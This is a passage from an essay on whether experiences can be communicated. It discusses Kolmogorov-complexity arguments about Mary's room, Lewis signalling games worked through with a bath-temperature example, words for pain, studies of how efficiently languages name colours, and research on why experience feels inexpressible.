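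For these reasons, Ji and colleagues use *Kolmogorov complexity*. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. If x and y are Ann's and Ben's experiences, written as lists of numbers, K(x|y) measures how much information one would have to add to Ben's experience to get Ann's. Thoughts of tennis and thoughts of Beethoven have little in common, so the program would be long.

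Their main result concerns how much a hearer's own brain helps. Let s be Ann's experience and m her message, and let a and b be complete descriptions of how Ann's and Ben's brains behave. Then, averaged over the experiences that could have produced the message,

K(s|m, b) ≤ H(S|m) + K(a|b) + c

where c is a constant. H(S|m) is what the message would leave open even to someone who knew exactly how Ann's brain works. K(a|b) is small if the two brains are alike, because a short program can then turn a description of one into a description of the other. This fits the common observation that it is easier to explain an experience to someone similar. But the theorem gives only a ceiling on the loss. As two people become less alike, the ceiling rises, and the actual loss may or may not rise with it.

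Ji and colleagues apply this to Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has never seen any. They attribute her difficulty with Ann's description of seeing red to the difference between the two women's brains, not to missing knowledge. Memorising how brains respond to red does not make her own brain respond that way. They conclude that when she first sees colour, Mary gains something most like a new ability, as Lewis thought.

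Ji and colleagues' conclusion may be right, but their measure does not support it. Mary's memories are part of her brain, and they count long-term knowledge among the features that determine how a brain behaves. If Mary has memorised a complete description of Ann's brain, a fairly short program could extract it, for instance by simulating Mary while she recites what she knows. K(a|b) is then small, and the theorem implies that Mary loses little more than someone with a brain just like Ann's. Kolmogorov complexity measures how hard it is to produce a *description* of an experience. Mary could produce one before she left the room, even though Ann's words failed to reproduce the experience itself in her.

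Ji and colleagues also say that experiences are "describable in principle", even to a listener with no background knowledge, because K(s) is always finite. This assumes that a finite list of numbers can capture an experience completely. Anyone who thinks Mary learns a new fact would reject that assumption.

### Lost bits and lost meaning

Suppose Ann asks Ben for the blue mug, and there is only one blue mug on the shelf. The word "blue" leaves out 7 of the 10 bits about the mug's shade, but Ben brings the right mug and has understood her perfectly, because she was not trying to tell him the exact shade. Entropy counts every difference between states equally, whether or not it matters to anyone. Losing one bit can matter far more than losing seven, for example if a mushroom picker needs it to know whether a mushroom is poisonous.

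Ann can also convey more bits by saying more, and people who often need finer distinctions create new terms, such as the manufacturers' colour names that *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) mentions. The detail lost in a single word therefore reflects how much time and effort the speaker is willing to spend, and does not limit what the language can express. But more words cannot restore detail that the speaker's brain has already discarded.

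Still, most conversations end long before the speaker has supplied every bit. If Ann's words meant everything she had in mind, Ben would almost never grasp their meaning.

### A language with two words

In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis gave a simple model of how signals can have a meaning that both people grasp. In his *signalling games*, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees only the signal, then acts, and both succeed if the act suits the state. One of Lewis's examples is the legend of Paul Revere, in which a man in a church tower hangs out one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. The opposite arrangement would have worked just as well if Revere had known about it. One lantern means "by land" because of how the two men use it, and neither has to know how an advancing army looks to the other.

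Two signals are enough for two states, but speakers usually have far fewer words than states to describe. Suppose Ann wants to tell Ben how hot a bath is. The coldest bath anyone runs is 0, the hottest is 1, and every temperature in between is equally likely. Ben guesses the temperature, trying to make the square of his error as small as possible on average. If Ann says nothing, his best guess is 0.5, and the average squared error is 1/12.

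Now give them two words, "cool" for baths below some point s and "warm" for the rest. Ben should guess the middle of whichever range he hears. In a range of length L, the average squared distance from the middle is L²/12, and the bath falls in that range with probability L. The average squared error is therefore

[s³ + (1 − s)³] / 12

This is smallest when s is 0.5, where it equals 1/48, a quarter of its value without words. With k words that divide the scale equally, it is 1/(12k²), or 1/768 for eight words.

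If the bath is at 0.37, Ann says "cool" and Ben guesses 0.25. He is wrong about the temperature, but he has understood her, because "cool" means that the bath is in the lower half. The word has a definite meaning that both of them know, although Ann had something more precise in mind.

They don't need to draw the line in the same place either. Suppose Ann splits the scale at 0.5 and Ben at 0.6. They choose the same word for 90 per cent of baths and differ only about those between 0.5 and 0.6. When Ann speaks, Ben guesses 0.3 or 0.8, the middles of his own ranges.

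| | Ben's guesses | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| **No words** | 0.5 | 0.0833 |
| **Both split at 0.5** | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.0208 |
| **Ann splits at 0.5, Ben at 0.6** | 0.3 or 0.8 | 0.0233 |
| **Both split at 0.6** | 0.3 or 0.8 | 0.0233 |

Two words that Ann and Ben use differently still remove 72 per cent of the error, compared with 75 per cent when both split at 0.5. If Ann moved her line to match Ben's, they would do no better. They could go on for years without noticing the difference. There may then be no answer to whether a bath at 0.55 is "warm", because nothing they do with the word has settled it.

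The best place for the line also depends on what people need to talk about. If they talk about hotter baths more often, in proportion to the baths' place on the scale, the best place for the line moves to about 0.62. Ann and Ben may draw the line in different places because they learned the words in households with different baths.

### Exchanging the hearer's inner states

Nothing so far has depended on what goes on in Ben's mind when he hears a word. Suppose "cool" puts him in a state P, which leads him to guess 0.25, and "warm" puts him in a state Q, which leads him to guess 0.75. If the two states were exchanged throughout, so that "cool" produced Q and Q led him to guess 0.25, while "warm" produced P and P led him to guess 0.75, he would make the same guesses as before. Success depends only on the bath, so Ann and Ben would do exactly as well, and the difference between P and Q is irrelevant,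 like the beetle in the box. The exchange has to be consistent, because if "cool" produced Q but Q still led to a guess of 0.75, Ben would soon discover that something was wrong.

The words "cool" and "warm" therefore sort baths and not Ben's inner states. Something in Ben must differ when he hears one word rather than the other, or he couldn't respond to them differently. But the game does not require that difference to match Ann's, or to be one she could recognise.

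### Words for pain

When people talk about pain, success depends on the speaker's inner state. Suppose a patient can call a pain "burning" or "aching", and each of the doctor's two treatments works on only one kind. If the patient begins to have aching pains but still calls them burning, the doctor will choose the wrong treatment. So these words sort the patient's inner states. The doctor's inner states can still be swapped without affecting the result, as long as "burning" still leads to the right prescription.

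It is harder to say whether the words sort pains by how they *feel*. A patient's burning pains might feel the way aching pains feel to everyone else, but have the usual causes of burning pain and respond to the usual treatment. The patient would still have learned to call them "burning". The game links the word to the pain's causes and effects. It links the word to the feeling as well only if the feeling cannot vary independently of those causes and effects. Structuralists about experience believe that it cannot, but their opponents disagree.

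Besides treatment, a patient may want the doctor to know what the pain is like. This requires what the doctor imagines to resemble what the patient feels, so exchanging the doctor's inner states would now make a difference. Ann and Ben can both put a hand in the bath, but the patient and doctor can't check whether the doctor has imagined the pain correctly. The doctor may still have done so, since human bodies and brains are much alike, but if not, they can't detect the mistake and correct their words.

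The same difficulty affects words for how bad a pain is. A patient might call any pain above the middle of the scale "severe", while the doctor reserves the word for somewhat worse pain. They have no shared sample of pain to check the word against, so they have to rely on outward signs, such as whether the patient can sleep.

### How efficiently languages name colours

If words work as they do in the bath game, languages should divide the world in ways that tell hearers a lot relative to the number of distinctions speakers have to make. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on colour.

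Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, analysed the names that speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies, and speakers of American English, gave to 330 colour chips. In their model, a speaker has a chip in mind but perceives its colour with some uncertainty, so the speaker's meaning M is a blurred region of colour space centred on the chip. The listener hears a word W and tries to reconstruct that region. The *complexity* of a naming system is I(M;W), the number of bits about the speaker's meaning that the choice of word preserves. Its *accuracy* is I(W;U), the number of bits that the word supplies about U, the colour itself. The best system makes this quantity as small as possible:

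I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The number β sets how much weight accuracy gets. When β is 1 or less, the best system uses a single word for everything. As β rises, new colour categories appear at certain values, until every chip has its own name.

All the languages came close to the theoretical limit, with an average deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older theory that measured complexity by counting colour words instead of bits. The artificial systems that the formula produced also looked much like real ones. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, attribute much of the variation among languages to small differences in β.

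A sensible way of dividing up the colours can still fall far short of the limit on efficiency. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, tested this using convexity, a popular idea of what makes a category sensible. A category is *convex* if it includes everything that lies between any two of its members, so a word for two blues also covers the blues between them. Imel and Zaslavsky generated 971,525 naming systems with perfectly convex categories and found that many were very inefficient. They also shifted the categories of real languages around the colour circle. The shifted versions were still highly convex, but efficiency distinguished the real languages from them much better than convexity did.

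A weaker point is the model's assumption about how often speakers need to talk about each colour. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, varied the parts of the model in small artificial worlds and found that this assumption had the most influence on whether efficient categories were also convex. Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred what people talked about from the colour names themselves instead of observing it, so their measure of efficiency partly depends on the data it is meant to explain. They reduced this problem by making the estimate from some of the languages and testing it on others. The model also assumes an ideal listener and a noiseless channel, which *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) notes is not always realistic.

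A vocabulary can become efficient without anyone designing it. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) used neural networks to simulate speakers. When the networks both learned colour names from earlier networks and used them to communicate, the names became efficient and similar to human ones. Learning alone or communication alone gave less clear results. A narrow channel also seems to be important. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) found that the efficiency of their networks' colour names depended on using separate, word-like signals. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, efficiency can also help explain the meanings of words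 far removed from the senses, such as "most", "must" and "someone".

These results support the view that colour words sort coloured things, and do so well. We learn less from them about experience. The model uses the similarity structure of colour experience, because distances in its colour space reflect how different colours look to people. But it represents what the speaker has in mind by the chips that thought might apply to. If tomatoes looked to Ben as leaves look to Ann, and the similarities among his colours were unchanged, the model's complexity and accuracy would be the same.

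### How much speakers of one language agree

Zaslavsky and colleagues averaged the answers of all the speakers of each language, so a language can be close to the limit even if its speakers often disagree. The Hadza, a people of Tanzania, disagree a great deal. According to *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, the average Hadza participant named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and the group as a whole gave each tile about eight different names. Yet when one person used the same name for several tiles, those tiles usually belonged to a single colour category found in languages around the world. The Hadza seem to group colours much as other people do, but they have not settled on shared names for the groups.

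English speakers agree more. Nearly all of them call a ripe tomato red, though *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* observes that one person may call a color "turquoise" when another calls it "blue".

Agreement about where a word applies can hide other differences. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) assigned each of 1,799 people in the United States one animal or one American politician. They asked 36 questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Everyone answered each question twice, and their two answers matched 88 per cent of the time, so they were not guessing.

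Marti and colleagues used a statistical method to sort people with similar answers into groups. The method favoured a small number of groups unless the data required more, but it still found 5 to 13 for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They used a technique from ecology for estimating the number of unseen species, and concluded that common nouns have at least 10 to 30 variants of meaning in the population. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians, and the number of groups was similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

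One figure from Marti and colleagues probably makes people look less alike than they are. They put agreement between two people at 50 per cent on average, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent, and say that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a question has only two answers and a share p of a large group gives one of them, two members of the group agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than a half. The figure must therefore measure something stricter than simple agreement.

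The participants also overestimated how many others shared their views. On most questions they expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, even when hardly anyone did. These results fit Locke's view that speakers assume, without checking, that their listeners share their ideas.

These people may still mean the same thing by "seal". Marti and colleagues never asked them which animals are seals, and they would presumably all point to the same ones at a zoo. This is especially clear with the politicians, because "Abraham Lincoln" refers to one man however differently people think of him. If a word's meaning is what it applies to, the study found many different concepts among people who share the same meaning.

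Such differences can still cause misunderstandings. If Ann says a dancer moves like a seal, Ben knows which animal she has in mind but may not know whether she means it as a compliment. People can also disagree about what a word applies to in cases they have never had to settle in everyday talk. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable for tax purposes. It chose "vegetable", reasoning that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words rather than the botanical one.

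### Why it feels as if something is left over

Fully describing a gravel path would take an enormous number of words, but people rarely call gravel paths inexpressible. They describe their experiences that way much more often. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) attributes this to the limited amount that words can convey, combined with a strong wish to communicate.

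Fernando and colleagues cite an estimate that the optic nerve sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, and other estimates that people can consciously report only a few hundred bits per second. Adults read about four words per second, which Fernando and colleagues convert to 190 bits by counting eight bits for each letter. This overstates the rate, since four words from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most about 62 bits.

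Fernando and colleagues also argue that humans have an unusually strong drive to make others understand their inner states. Apes, for example, can tell when they are uncertain but do not invent signs for what their states are like, whereas people constantly invent new words, metaphors and works of art to convey theirs. Each of these leaves out part of the experience, and people keep paying attention to that part because they want others to grasp the whole. According to Fernando and colleagues, this "inevitable leftover" produces the feeling that experience is inexpressible. They claim only to have explained why people are so inclined to think experience is something more than physical, not to have shown whether it is.

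For this to work, people must be able to tell that something is left over even when they can't say what it is. Ji and colleagues suggest that an attractor could include an estimate of how many different patterns of activity lead to it, and so of how much detail the brain has discarded. A viewer in Sperling's experiment could then truthfully report having seen more letters than she can name.

The proposal fits grief and illness well, because people who suffer them very much want others to understand. It fits simple experiences less well. In the example with 1,024 shades, identifying the colour of a plain red wall takes only 10 bits, which a few words can supply. Yet the look of red is the standard example of something that words can't capture. Fernando and colleagues could answer that seeing even a plain wall involves a great many links between how the eyes move and what they receive, and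 that the word "red" describes none of them. But Mary's textbooks could describe all of those links, so a shortage of bits is probably not the whole explanation.

Researchers could test the claim about motivation. If Fernando and colleagues are right, people who care little whether others understand them should be less likely to call their experiences inexpressible, even if their experiences are just as rich.
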